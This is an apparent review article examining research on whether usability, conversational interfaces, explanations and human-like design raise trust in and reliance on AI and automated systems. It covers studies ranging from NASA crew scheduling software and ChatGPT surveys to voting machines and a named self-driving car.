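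### Scheduling an astronaut's day

A large team of flight controllers plans astronauts' schedules, and astronauts who fall behind work out the changes with the ground. On a distant mission, messages would take too long for this, so NASA is studying software that would let crews plan their own days. Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski tested one such program, Playbook, in *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*. Users drag activities onto a timeline, and the program marks in red any activity that violates a constraint.

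Thirty-one people took part, on average with little experience of planning. One group filled a nearly empty timeline with 24 activities, while the other rearranged a timeline that already held most of them. After nine trials, everyone completed a questionnaire about trust and another about the experience of using the program. They trusted Playbook a good deal, at 5.94 out of 7 on average, and their trust correlated with all six qualities on the second questionnaire:

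| Quality | Roughly what it covers | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | overall liking | 0.69 |
| Dependability | whether the program feels predictable and secure | 0.67 |
| Efficiency | getting things done without needless effort | 0.64 |
| Stimulation | whether it is interesting to use | 0.59 |
| Novelty | whether it seems new and inventive | 0.51 |
| Perspicuity | how easy it is to learn and understand | 0.41 |

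Trust did not correlate significantly with participants' general tendency to trust automation, their confidence with technology, their workload or their planning experience. Marquez and colleagues concluded that usability may play a bigger role in how people learn to trust such a program. The result surprised them because there was little earlier evidence of a strong relationship.

The correlation of 0.67 between dependability and trust partly reflects people giving similar answers to similar questions, because the trust questionnaire also asks whether the system is secure and dependable. Perspicuity, which is closest to what most people mean by "easy to use", has the lowest correlation with trust. This ranking is uncertain, because with about 30 participants a correlation of 0.41 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.7.

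Marquez and colleagues warn that more automation in tools like Playbook could lead people to accept errors, and they suggest that highly user-friendly features might be a way to calibrate trust. That suggestion does not follow from their results, because Playbook was equally reliable throughout the experiment and had the same capability for every participant.

The participants were probably right to trust Playbook, since it worked, but the study didn't test whether they would have noticed if it hadn't. If NASA had also tested a faulty version that failed to mark one violation in four, better usability might have raised trust in the working version from 5 to 6 and left trust in the faulty one at 3, which would have helped people tell them apart. Or it might have raised trust in both versions by a point, so that people trusted the faulty one more as well. In either case, the correlation between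 usability and trust would be the same among people who saw only the working version.

### Surveys of people who use language models

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science. The students rated ChatGPT on seven qualities, and ease of use got the highest average, 4.0 out of 5. Ease of use correlated with overall trust at 0.437, about as strongly as transparency (0.443) but less strongly than perceived expertise (0.551).

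Bouyzourn and Birch then put all seven ratings into one regression, which estimates how trust varies with each rating when the others stay the same. The coefficient for ease was 0.12, no longer statistically significant (p = 0.311). Perceived expertise (0.34) and a rating of how ethically ChatGPT handles risk (0.19) remained significant. Among students who gave ChatGPT the same ratings otherwise, those who found it easier to use did not detectably trust it more. The regression could easily have missed a small effect, since the sample was modest and the seven ratings overlapped.

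Other surveys also find a modest association between ease and trust after controlling for people's other opinions. In *Why do I use generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) to seek health information?*, the standardised coefficient for convenience was 0.127, compared with 0.314 for competence and 0.393 for human-likeness. With everything else in the model held equal, people who rate convenience one standard deviation higher are expected to report trust 0.127 standard deviations higher. *Supporting creative agency*, a survey about generative AI in art education, reports coefficients of 0.204 for expected ease and 0.202 for expected usefulness.

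The Edinburgh survey also provides some evidence about whether students trust ChatGPT more for tasks it does well. Of eleven tasks, they trusted it least for finding references (2.19 out of 5), which it was known to make up. One postgraduate had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up some of its references and found that they did not exist. Another student trusted it for debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Both could check ChatGPT's output, and their ability to do so had little to do with how pleasant it was to use.

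Bouyzourn and Birch nonetheless see a sign of automation bias in the survey, because overall trust in ChatGPT correlated more strongly with trust in its references (0.312) than with trust in it for any other task. The correlation seems too little evidence for that. People who trust ChatGPT even for references may be the people who trust it for most things, and the survey did not test whether any of them accepted a false reference.

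### Usable systems that people only half trust

Users can also give a system high ratings for usability but middling ones for trust. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (2026), domain experts gave an assistant for modelling business processes an average of 67.2 out of 100 for usability and 48.8 for trust. Even the highest individual trust score, 59.38, was just below the 60 that the study considered acceptable.

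The study calls this a "usability-trust gap". The 18-point difference means little in itself, because the two questionnaires measure different things and nobody knows how much trust should go with a given usability score. The answers to individual questions are more useful. The experts found the responses relevant and useful and did not suspect the system of bad intentions, but they doubted that its output was reliable and correct. Evidently, people who can judge a tool's output can find the tool usable without trusting it. The experts may still have doubted the system too much or too little.

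In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied CoSLR, their system that uses language models to help researchers write systematic literature reviews. These reviews are meant to find and summarise all the relevant studies on a question. If a researcher trusts a false summary and publishes it, later researchers may build on it. CoSLR therefore has checkpoints where the researcher must approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report.

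In late 2025, 63 people, mainly students and researchers in software engineering, used CoSLR for about 15 minutes each. They rated its usability 3.78 out of 5 on average, but their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" averaged 3.02. For trust, about 30% gave a low rating (1 or 2), 35% were neutral, and 35% gave a high rating (4 or 5).

Islam and colleagues measured no behaviour, so their study does not show that a pleasant interface led a third of the participants to skip their checks. They did not record whether anyone opened a source, corrected a summary or approved a false claim. They also did not assess how accurate the summaries were, so a rating of 4 might have been too high or about right. Some participants may have taken "additional" checking to mean checking beyond the mandatory checkpoints, in which case they could trust the output highly and still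 intend to check it.

Islam and colleagues also did not report a correlation between usability and trust. They found a correlation of 0.30 between trust and the amount of time people expected to save, and they suggest that a general enthusiasm for AI might explain both. Nobody completed a full review, so the savings were guesses, and the question had no option for losing time. On other questions, 11.1% of participants said the tool was less efficient than their usual methods, and 69.8% wanted more opportunities to intervene manually.

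Users can pass each checkpoint in the study with a single confirmation. Making the confirmation easier to find would improve the interface but wouldn't make anyone read the summary. Islam and colleagues propose more demanding checks where errors would do the most harm, such as asking the user to open a cited source before approving the final report.

### Other explanations for the correlation

People who like a product may rate it highly on everything, a pattern called a halo effect. The Playbook results look somewhat like one. Novelty correlated with trust at 0.51, although whether software seems novel has no obvious bearing on whether it will catch a scheduling conflict. Perspicuity, or how easy the program is to learn, correlated less with trust than novelty did. The reverse would be more likely if ease of learning were what made people trust the program, but with so few participants the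 difference could be chance.

Larger surveys show the same pattern. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, Zhang (2026) had 654 Chinese office workers try a chatbot that gives advice about sitting too much. They rated its ease of use at 3.86 and their trust at 3.57. The survey also measured usefulness, safety, satisfaction and intention to use the chatbot. All six scales correlated with one another at between 0.35 and 0.65, so the correlation between ease of use and trust is not very informative. People who already used AI chatbots often gave higher ratings on every scale, although the difference for safety was no longer significant once Zhang adjusted for other characteristics.

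Asking about ease and trust in the same questionnaire adds to the problem, because people may try to be consistent and some tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. *How Low Can You Go?* also warns that scores on the System Usability Scale, a widely used questionnaire, may cover too narrow a range even when people fail at their task, which could make correlations with trust inaccurate. A narrow range usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is, while a shared questionnaire usually makes it look stronger, so it is hard to say whether a particular figure is too low or too high.

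Trust may also make a system seem easier to use. People who trust a chatbot use it more, and it becomes easier with practice. In the Edinburgh survey, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than other students did (3.43 against 2.85), and the two groups differed most on ease of use.

Survey researchers usually assume a direction of influence between usability ratings and trust. *Supporting creative agency*, a survey in art education, assumes that expected ease of use influences trust. *Factors influencing medical students' adoption of AI educational agents* assumes that trust influences the expected usefulness of an AI system, and cites a Thai survey in which trust also influenced expected ease. The art education and Thai surveys each supported the direction they had assumed, but this is weak evidence for that direction. When two ratings are put on the same standardised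 scale, the slope for predicting trust from ease is identical to the slope for predicting ease from trust. More elaborate models, including those that build on the technology acceptance model, also need some outside reason to prefer one direction.

Finally, ease and trust might both depend on how well the system works. Students who use ChatGPT for tasks it does well get a good answer at the first attempt, so it seems easier and more trustworthy to them than to students who use it for harder tasks, rephrase the question three times and still get a wrong answer. If students' experience of ChatGPT's accuracy correlated at 0.66 with both ease and trust, then ease and trust would correlate at 0.66 × 0.66 = 0.44, almost exactly what Bouyzourn and Birch found, even if neither affected the other.

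This would be a good sign for calibration, because trust would follow reliability, but it would not be a reason to improve the interface. It cannot explain the Playbook correlations, because that program worked equally well for everyone. Participants may still have formed different impressions of how well it worked, though.

The Edinburgh regression does not settle whether ease of use raises trust. Ease no longer had a significant coefficient once perceived expertise and the other ratings were in the model, but this would also happen if ease made ChatGPT *seem* more expert and that impression then raised trust, which is roughly what Hoff and Bashir's model implies. In that case, a company could gain trust by polishing its interface without making its answers more accurate. It would gain no trust this way if real accuracy caused the ratings of both ease and trust. To tell these explanations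 apart, researchers have to change the interface while keeping the answers the same.

Comparisons between products also reflect the products' reputations. Acemyan and Kortum (2012), cited by Marquez and colleagues, suggest that brands and advertising may hide the link between usability and trust, because users do not judge a product only by their own experience. Marquez and colleagues argue that astronauts' trust in their tools depends on experience alone, because the tools are specialised and have no competitors. A good reputation could equally create a link between usability and trust ratings across products, if people expect well-known brands to be both easy to use and dependable. Having no alternative also limits how trust can affect people's use of a system. *The Trust in Voting Systems (TVS) Measure* points out that American voters must use the system at their polling station or not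 vote at all.

### Design and reliability in the meta-analyses

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined 30 studies that compared groups or conditions and 16 that reported correlations. In the group comparisons, factors related to the automation had an average effect on trust of 0.53 standard deviations, which means that the average person in the higher-trust condition trusts the automation more than about 70% of people in the other condition do. Factors related to the person had nearly as large an effect, at 0.49. In the correlational studies, the two were further apart, at 0.41 for the automation and 0.16 for the person.

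These figures do not separate the effect of design from that of performance, because the automation category covers both a system's features and its capabilities. An effect of 0.53 could come mostly from fewer errors, mostly from better design, or from some of each. An earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Affecting Trust In Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), suggested that changing a robot's design might correct badly calibrated trust, but "design" is also much broader than ease of use.

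In *Trust in AI*, Hancock (2021) later presented a meta-analysis he had carried out with three colleagues. They found that an AI system's reliability predicted trust, but so did its human-likeness, which may be unrelated to how well it performs. Hancock called reliability critical and described the rigorous research on trust in AI as "threadbare". He also warned that the model could be used to increase trust "even in malevolent systems". Because the meta-analysis included only studies that had measured trust as an outcome, it helps designers raise or lower trust, but not necessarily match it to what a system can do.

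### From trust ratings to behaviour

Even if better usability raises trust ratings, those ratings may be poor predictors of what people will do. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 25 correlations between trust ratings and dependence on automation, meaning how often people used or agreed with it. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in dependence. The correlations ranged from -0.23 to 0.71, though the highest came from a study of six people. The figure of 0.425 from the language-model experiment described earlier is well above the average but within this range.

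The relationship is weak partly because people's confidence in their own skill also affects what they do, as Lee and See noted. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence.

Difficult tasks can also push trust and dependence in opposite directions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that automation makes more errors when a task gets harder, which may reduce people's trust in it, but they also feel less able to manage alone and may depend on it more.

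Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also looked at experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. People's opinions can therefore follow a system's quality fairly well while their behaviour changes less. A survey might show well-calibrated trust among people who still ignore a good system or go along with a bad one.

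If ease of use affects dependence only by raising trust, ease and dependence should correlate at about 0.07. This rough estimate multiplies the correlation between ease and trust from Bouyzourn and Birch (0.437) by the correlation between trust and dependence from Patton (0.15). Ease would then explain less than half of one per cent of the variation in dependence between people. These figures give little support to either the hope that people will use likeable systems well or the fear that they will follow them blindly. But ease may also affect behaviour without changing trust, through the effort of checking an answer.

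Trust may matter more for whether people check the automation. In Patton's review, people who reported more trust spent less time looking at the automation, with an average correlation of -0.31. This fits Lee and See's point that operators may monitor automation less when they trust it highly. However, the average combines only three correlations, two from a study of 35 people and one from a study of six people.

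## Experiments that make a system easier to use

Researchers can randomly assign people to an easier or a harder interface and compare what they do. This removes a problem with surveys, because people who like technology should be about equally common in each group. But an easier interface often also gives people different information, so it can be hard to tell whether the ease or the information changed their behaviour.

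### Choosing a car with a language model

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between two cars, five times. The better car had more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. One group used a search engine that returned links. The other used a search tool based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, which answered in sentences and could do the arithmetic.

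In the fifth choice, GPT-3.5 tended to get one car's cargo space wrong because it gave the space with the back seats up instead of folded down.

| | Web search | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |
| Right choices, four routine tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right choices, error task | 93% | 47% |

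The tool was faster and more pleasant to use than web search, and about as accurate on routine tasks. On the error task, its users did about half as well as people who searched the web.

According to the logs, none of the tool's users caught its error. The 47% who chose correctly had worded their questions in ways that got a right answer, while the others got a wrong answer and chose wrongly. Of the 30 people who asked only one question, 23 got a wrong answer and all 23 followed it. Nobody who saw a wrong figure asked about it again, even though it was a strangely small cargo space for a large car.

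Ease of use raised users' satisfaction by 1.3 points but did not increase their trust, at least by the one measure available. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally. Many of the easier tool's users had just received a wrong answer, though, so their ratings should have been lower.

The comparison with web search does not show that ease caused the over-reliance. People who searched the web could find pages with the correct figure, so they did not have the same error to catch. If a page had given them the wrong figure, they might have noticed it by comparing sources, or they might have copied it.

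The errors also matter less if tasks like the fifth one are rare. If the tool's three-point advantage on routine tasks is real (it was not statistically significant), its users would make more right choices overall as long as fewer than about 6% of their tasks were like the fifth. They would also save half their time.

In a second experiment, all 120 participants used the same language-model tool, and only the look of its answers varied. The researchers used GPT-3, an older model, because it showed the probability it had assigned to each part of its answer. One group saw figures with a probability of 50% or less in red, another saw those figures in red and the rest in green, and a third saw plain text. On the last of three choices, where the tool's first answer was often wrong, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of the red-only group and 58% of the red-and-green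 group.

The coloured highlighting helped because people asked more questions when the answer was doubtful. Among people with highlighting who put the whole comparison into their first question, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up on the second task, where the answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 did on the third. Without highlighting, only 2 of 19 did on either task. People with highlighting spent somewhat more time and rated the experience slightly lower (3.7 and 3.9, against 4.2), though the differences in ratings were not significant.

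This was a favourable test of highlighting. The researchers had supplied the tool with the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the third task, so the low-confidence figures were usually wrong and a second question could correct them. Even with this help, more than 40% of people still chose the wrong car. A real warning signal may be much less accurate, like the automated version of the sidebar that Zhang and colleagues tried, which did barely better than chance.

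### Newer models and other search tasks

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* in spring 2023, when GPT-3.5 was the most advanced OpenAI model they could build into their own tool. Models have improved greatly since then, so the results are a poor guide to how often people now receive wrong answers. They may be a better guide to what people do with wrong answers.

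*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) provides more recent evidence from a study that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers altered an AI summary to give a wrong answer to medical questions, people's own answers became less accurate. This suggests that people still follow fluent wrong answers, although the study did not replicate the car experiment. All three questions came from the researchers, and people might have been more careful with questions about their own health.

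*Search or Chat?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which people finished tasks faster with ChatGPT than with Google and rated its information more highly, although ChatGPT did poorly on fact-checking tasks. It also describes research by Melumad and Yun, with more than 10,000 participants, in which people who learned from language-model summaries gained shallower knowledge. People with shallow knowledge of a subject are presumably less likely to notice errors in later answers about it.

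But a conversational interface is not always easier. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people looked for live events. Having only a chat interface led people to search for longer, feel less satisfied, and put a lower dollar value on the events they chose. Some questioned the chatbot for a long time before they found an event they liked. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a chatbot is easier for a particular task before they attribute any effect to its ease of use.

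### Two ways to speed up checking

The theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits implies that faster checking should reduce over-reliance. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of speeding up checking. They showed people details, such as where a study took place, that an AI system had extracted from news articles about threatened animals, and asked whether each detail was correct.

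The model had made no mistakes on these articles, so the researchers told it to write plausible wrong answers as well, and about 30% of the details were wrong. For example, one wrong answer gave Canada as the location of a study done in Scotland. One group checked the details against the whole article, a second saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

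The paragraphs and the explanations both made checking faster, and people remained confident in their judgements. People who saw the paragraphs judged the details about as accurately as those who had the whole article, but those who read the explanations accepted more answers and caught fewer errors.

Both aids saved time, so the time saved cannot by itself explain why the explanation group missed more errors. The paragraphs showed people the evidence, while the explanations gave them an argument. An explanation can also make a wrong answer seem more plausible. The researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, though for some of the wrong answers it explained why they were wrong instead. A model told to look for mistakes might help people more.

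Irons and colleagues recommend retrieved paragraphs as a good compromise for simple checks but suggest the whole document may be better for complex ones. Three paragraphs may be enough to confirm where a study took place, but they may leave out something that matters to its main finding.

### Explaining a loan decision in conversation

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation helps people use explanations of an AI system's advice ("XAI" means explainable AI). The 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from a system that was right 70% of the time.

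A control group received the advice without explanations. A second group could look through five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, such as which facts about the applicant had counted most and what would have changed the result. A third group got the same explanations by choosing questions from a menu in a chat window. A fourth group had a similar chat that steered them towards the facts they had relied on in their own first decision. The fifth group typed questions freely to an agent based on GPT-4, which selected explanations and put them into fluent prose.

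The table uses two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is how often people with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people with a right answer kept it when the AI's advice was wrong.

| Interface | Agreed with the AI | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
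| No explanations | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Menu chat | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Steered chat | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| Language-model agent | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

All four ways of presenting explanations led people to agree with the AI more and to give up more of their own right answers. Only the menu chat significantly increased how often people took right advice, compared with no explanations. The number of right decisions hardly changed, because the extra right advice people accepted was roughly offset by the extra wrong advice. Every group would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice, which would have made 70% of their decisions right.

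Moving the explanations from a dashboard to a menu-based chat did not significantly change how well people resisted wrong advice. The language-model agent made them worse at it, with its users keeping their initially correct answers 11% of the time, compared with 29% for dashboard users. These percentages are imprecise because each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, and only those on cases the person had first answered correctly counted.

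People with the dashboard or either menu-based chat found the AI more understandable and predictable than the control group did. But the interface had no significant effect on ratings of the AI's reliability and competence, or on general trust. The paper's abstract reports higher trust with the conversational interface than with the dashboard, but the difference was not significant. People who used the agent tended to trust the AI slightly less than dashboard users did, but this difference was not significant either.

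The group that was worst at resisting wrong advice did not report the most trust. This is evidence against the idea that a more fluent interface increases reliance by increasing trust.

He et al. suggest instead that explanations create an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something much better than they do. Two of their findings fit this. People who felt they understood the AI better over-relied on it more, and those who used the agent were worst at identifying the facts that had most influenced the AI's output.

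But He and colleagues did not directly measure the gap that defines such an illusion, between how well people think they understand and how well they actually do. Ratings of understanding also did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the menu-based chats. A better test would ask people to predict the AI's decisions about new applicants and to estimate how many predictions they would get right. If the illusion causes over-reliance, the people who overestimate their score most should also accept wrong advice most often.

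There are simpler explanations. The agent may have argued persuasively for whatever the AI had recommended, as the written justifications did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. People in the agent group may also have been tired, because they spent nearly three times as long on the study as the control group. That extra time also makes it doubtful that the agent was easier to use, even if the conversation felt natural.

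### A chatbot and a dashboard for factory data

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, compared a chatbot with a dashboard. The 134 participants were people who make decisions in industry, most of them middle or senior managers. They had to answer questions about a factory's machines. One group used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the other used a dashboard with charts and filters. Both groups had access to the same data.

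People first had to find the day with the lowest consumption. Later tasks were more complex and required them to combine more pieces of information.

| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Complex | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

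People found all three tasks less demanding with the chatbot than with the dashboard, although the difference was less than half as large in the complex task as in the simple one. They were clearly faster with the chatbot only in the simple task. Accuracy over all three tasks was 76% with the chatbot and 73% with the dashboard, not a significant difference.

Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chatbot saves people the effort of finding information, while a dashboard keeps many figures in view at once. In a complex task, chatbot users have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so part of the change may be due to practice, as dashboard users may have needed a task or two to learn where things were.

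After each task, participants rated how likely they would be to make a decision based only on the interface's information. Chatbot and dashboard users did not differ significantly (p = 0.438), nor did they differ when asked to suppose that a colleague had given a second opinion. But chatbot users were more willing than dashboard users to rely on the information if they could first verify it with another analytical tool.

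These participants found the chatbot less demanding but were no more willing to act on its answers without checking them, which is evidence against the claim that making a system easier to use always leads people to rely on it more. Their professional experience may have made them more careful, since managers know the consequences of a wrong production decision. But Figliè and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and people who intend to verify an answer may not do so on a busy day.

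### Voting machines that changed people's votes

An older experiment shows that people can check far less thoroughly than they say they do. After the disputed 2000 US election, many states bought electronic voting machines. In *The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines and How Votes Can Be Changed*, Everett (2007) had people vote in mock elections on both an electronic machine and one older system (a paper ballot, a lever machine or punch cards).

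In the third of Everett's studies, people rated the electronic voting machine 91.8 out of 100 on average on the System Usability Scale. The paper ballot scored 76.8, the lever machine 62.2 and the punch cards 57.8. Yet people did not vote significantly faster on the electronic machine or make significantly fewer errors. Across all the methods, more than a quarter of ballots contained at least one error. With the electronic machine, 6% of people walked away before casting their vote.

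Before casting a vote, people saw a review screen that listed their choices. In the second study, the software secretly added or removed two or eight contests on this list, and 17 of 53 people (32%) noticed. In the third study, it switched one, two or eight votes to another candidate or to no candidate, and 37 of 100 people noticed. People were not significantly more likely to notice eight changes than one, which suggests that many hardly looked at the list. Yet 95% of participants in the third study said they had checked their ballot somewhat or very carefully.

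Everett suggests that people missed the changes partly because they liked the machine and so assumed it worked properly. This is plausible, but the studies did not test it. The satisfaction scores for the electronic machine exclude everyone who noticed a change, so they cannot show whether more satisfied people missed more. Including those people would not have answered the question either, because people who discover that a machine has changed their vote presumably think less of it. A proper test would show the same altered list on a pleasant machine and an awkward one, then compare how many people noticed the changes.

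There is better evidence that people needed something to compare the screen with. In the third study, 60% of participants who were given a full list of candidates to vote for noticed the changes, compared with 18% of those who made their own choices. The ballot had 27 contests, and few people could remember every choice.

Knowing about the risk may also have helped people notice the changes. Of the 13 people who had carefully followed news about security problems with these machines, 7 noticed, compared with 3 of the 20 who had not followed it at all. The groups are small, and people who follow such news may be more careful in general.

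Nearly everyone thought the review screen was useful, but most people approved a list that was wrong. Although the machines were not AI systems and nobody asked them for advice, the screen did the same job as the approval steps in many AI products, such as those in CoSLR, the literature review system described earlier.

### Letting users adjust or correct a system

Some designers give users more control over a system's output, which can make it more satisfying to use. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people who avoid an algorithm because they have seen it make mistakes are more willing to use it if they have even a little control over its output, according to *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026).

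A little control can therefore reduce under-reliance with little loss of accuracy. Suppose an algorithm's forecasts of exam marks are wrong by 10 points on average, and a teacher's own forecasts are wrong by 15. If the teacher may change each of the algorithm's forecasts by up to 2 points, the average error can rise to at most 12, which is still better than the teacher's own. Giving users a little control is much harder to justify when the algorithm is less accurate than they are, because a small adjustment cannot correct a large error.

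Having to correct a system can also make people think less of it. In the first of three experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, 107 people reviewed images in which a system had supposedly put a box around every human face. The system was right on 80% of the images throughout. Some people only said whether each image was marked correctly, while others also had to fix the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones.

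The people who fixed the mistakes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time. Honeycutt and colleagues think spending time on errors makes them easier to remember. It made no significant difference whether people believed the system was learning from their corrections.

The paper's abstract also says that giving feedback lowered trust when there was an objectively correct answer. An earlier study by the same team had found this, but in the expanded experiment neither trust ratings nor perceived accuracy differed significantly between the groups, though the difference in perceived accuracy was close to significant.

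In the other two experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students reviewed a system that sorted passages into history and computer science. It showed the five words that had most influenced each decision, and some participants could replace them with words they thought more relevant. Neither being able to replace the words nor giving simpler feedback had a significant effect on trust.

The system was right 80% of the time in every round, but people's opinions of its accuracy changed. On average, people who reviewed faces thought it was becoming less accurate, and people who reviewed passages thought it was becoming more accurate. The average opinion also rose among people who gave no feedback on the passages and had no reason to think the system was learning.

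Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. A face is either in a box or not, but people can reasonably disagree about which words best identify a history text, and they may come to accept the system's choices. But the tasks also differed in how easily people could spot errors. A missing box is obvious at a glance, whereas a reader has to work through a passage to see that the system has misclassified it. An experiment that varied the subjectivity of a single task would be a better test of their explanation.

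## Experiments on appearance, human-likeness and tone

A designer can give a car a name or make a chatbot sound more confident without changing how well it works. If people then trust the system more, improved reliability cannot be the reason. Experiments that change only appearance or tone therefore isolate their effects more cleanly than comparisons between a chatbot and a dashboard, which also organise information differently. But training a language model to be friendlier can make it wrong more often, so a change in tone does not always leave accuracy unchanged.

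### Realistic displays

In an experiment by Yeh and Wickens (2001), *Display signaling in augmented reality*, 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for targets camouflaged in terrain shown at two levels of realism. An automated aid marked some of the targets, and its cues were correct either 100% or 75% of the time.

The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable, so people responded to reliability. More realistic imagery increased people's reliance on the cues when the cues were reliable.

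Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that realism did not directly influence trust in the display, and attributed its effects to targets being harder to see in the more realistic scenes. Relying more on a good cue is sensible when a target is hard to see. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, also found no direct effect on trust among 16 military personnel, half of whom steered through the terrain while the others watched. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

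There is better evidence that realism misleads people about how well they will perform. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, describe studies for the US Navy in which people preferred realistic displays and expected to do better with them, but did worse. For example, people liked miniature 3-D pictures of ships and aircraft more than abstract military symbols, but identified the symbols better. Many aircraft look alike in a realistic picture, and it can be hard to tell whether one is turning or descending.

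People also misjudged tools for catching up after an interruption, so a team that chose between the tools by asking users would have chosen the wrong one. Many participants, and many of the researchers' colleagues, predicted that a high-speed replay of the missed period would help. The replay was worse than no tool, because people missed new changes while they watched the old ones. People underestimated how much a plain table of important changes would help. It made responses up to 80% faster and eliminated misses.

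### A car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and some had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded voice. In the plain self-driving car, the experimenter read out nearly the same script as the recorded voice.

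After a first drive, people answered eight questions about trust. On the second drive, another car pulled out and hit them in a practically unavoidable crash. Waytz and colleagues measured how much each person's heart rate rose, and 42 students rated from video how startled each person looked. The researchers counted a calmer reaction as behavioural trust.

| Measure | Iris compared with the plain self-driving car |
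|---|---|
| Overall trust | higher by 0.48 standard deviations |
| Behavioural trust (calmness in the crash) | higher by 0.68 standard deviations |
| Trust on the questionnaire | no significant difference |
| Liking | no significant difference |
| Blame for the crash | lower by 0.44 standard deviations |

The two self-driving cars drove equally well, so Iris had not earned the higher overall trust.

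But people can stay calm in a car without relying on it more. The experiment didn't measure whether people with Iris took back control later or less often, and people in both self-driving cars rarely looked away from the simulator. The two signs of calmness correlated at only 0.28, so they may not reflect a single attitude.

Waytz and colleagues argue that people trusted Iris because they attributed a humanlike mind to it, and their statistical analysis fits this. But they measured this attribution by asking people how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. These are almost questions about driving ability, and people who think a car drives well will naturally say they trust it.

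The lower blame was reasonable, since the other driver had caused the crash. A proper test of calibration would also need a crash caused by the self-driving car. If people blamed Iris less for that crash too, the name and voice would be leading them to overlook its fault.

### Trust after a system starts to fail

de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, looked at what happens when a system gets worse. In three experiments, people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers was more resilient, meaning that it held up better as the advice deteriorated, and greater uncertainty magnified the difference. When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared.

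Whether resilience is good depends on how long the fault lasts. Suppose a person working alone gets 70% of decisions right, and an adviser that used to be right 90% of the time drops to 50%. Following it now adds an average of 0.2 mistakes per decision. If a friendly face leads her to keep following it for 15 more decisions, she will make about three more mistakes. But if the adviser recovers after five decisions, and a colleague with a plainer version has stopped following it and ignores it for the next 50, the colleague will make about ten more mistakes than she does over those 50.

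*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, a replication, casts doubt on the effect. In the study, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words, first alone and then with a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer. The recommendations went from always right to always wrong. Trust fell differently depending on the agent, but there was little evidence of resilience for any of them.

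Appearance may also affect people's feelings without affecting what they believe. In two experiments in *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. The robot's appearance did not affect how far the statement misled people, even when the researchers drew people's attention to how much they trusted it. Similarly, *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis based on video experiments, found that people may base their trust more on how an agent performs than on how human it seems.

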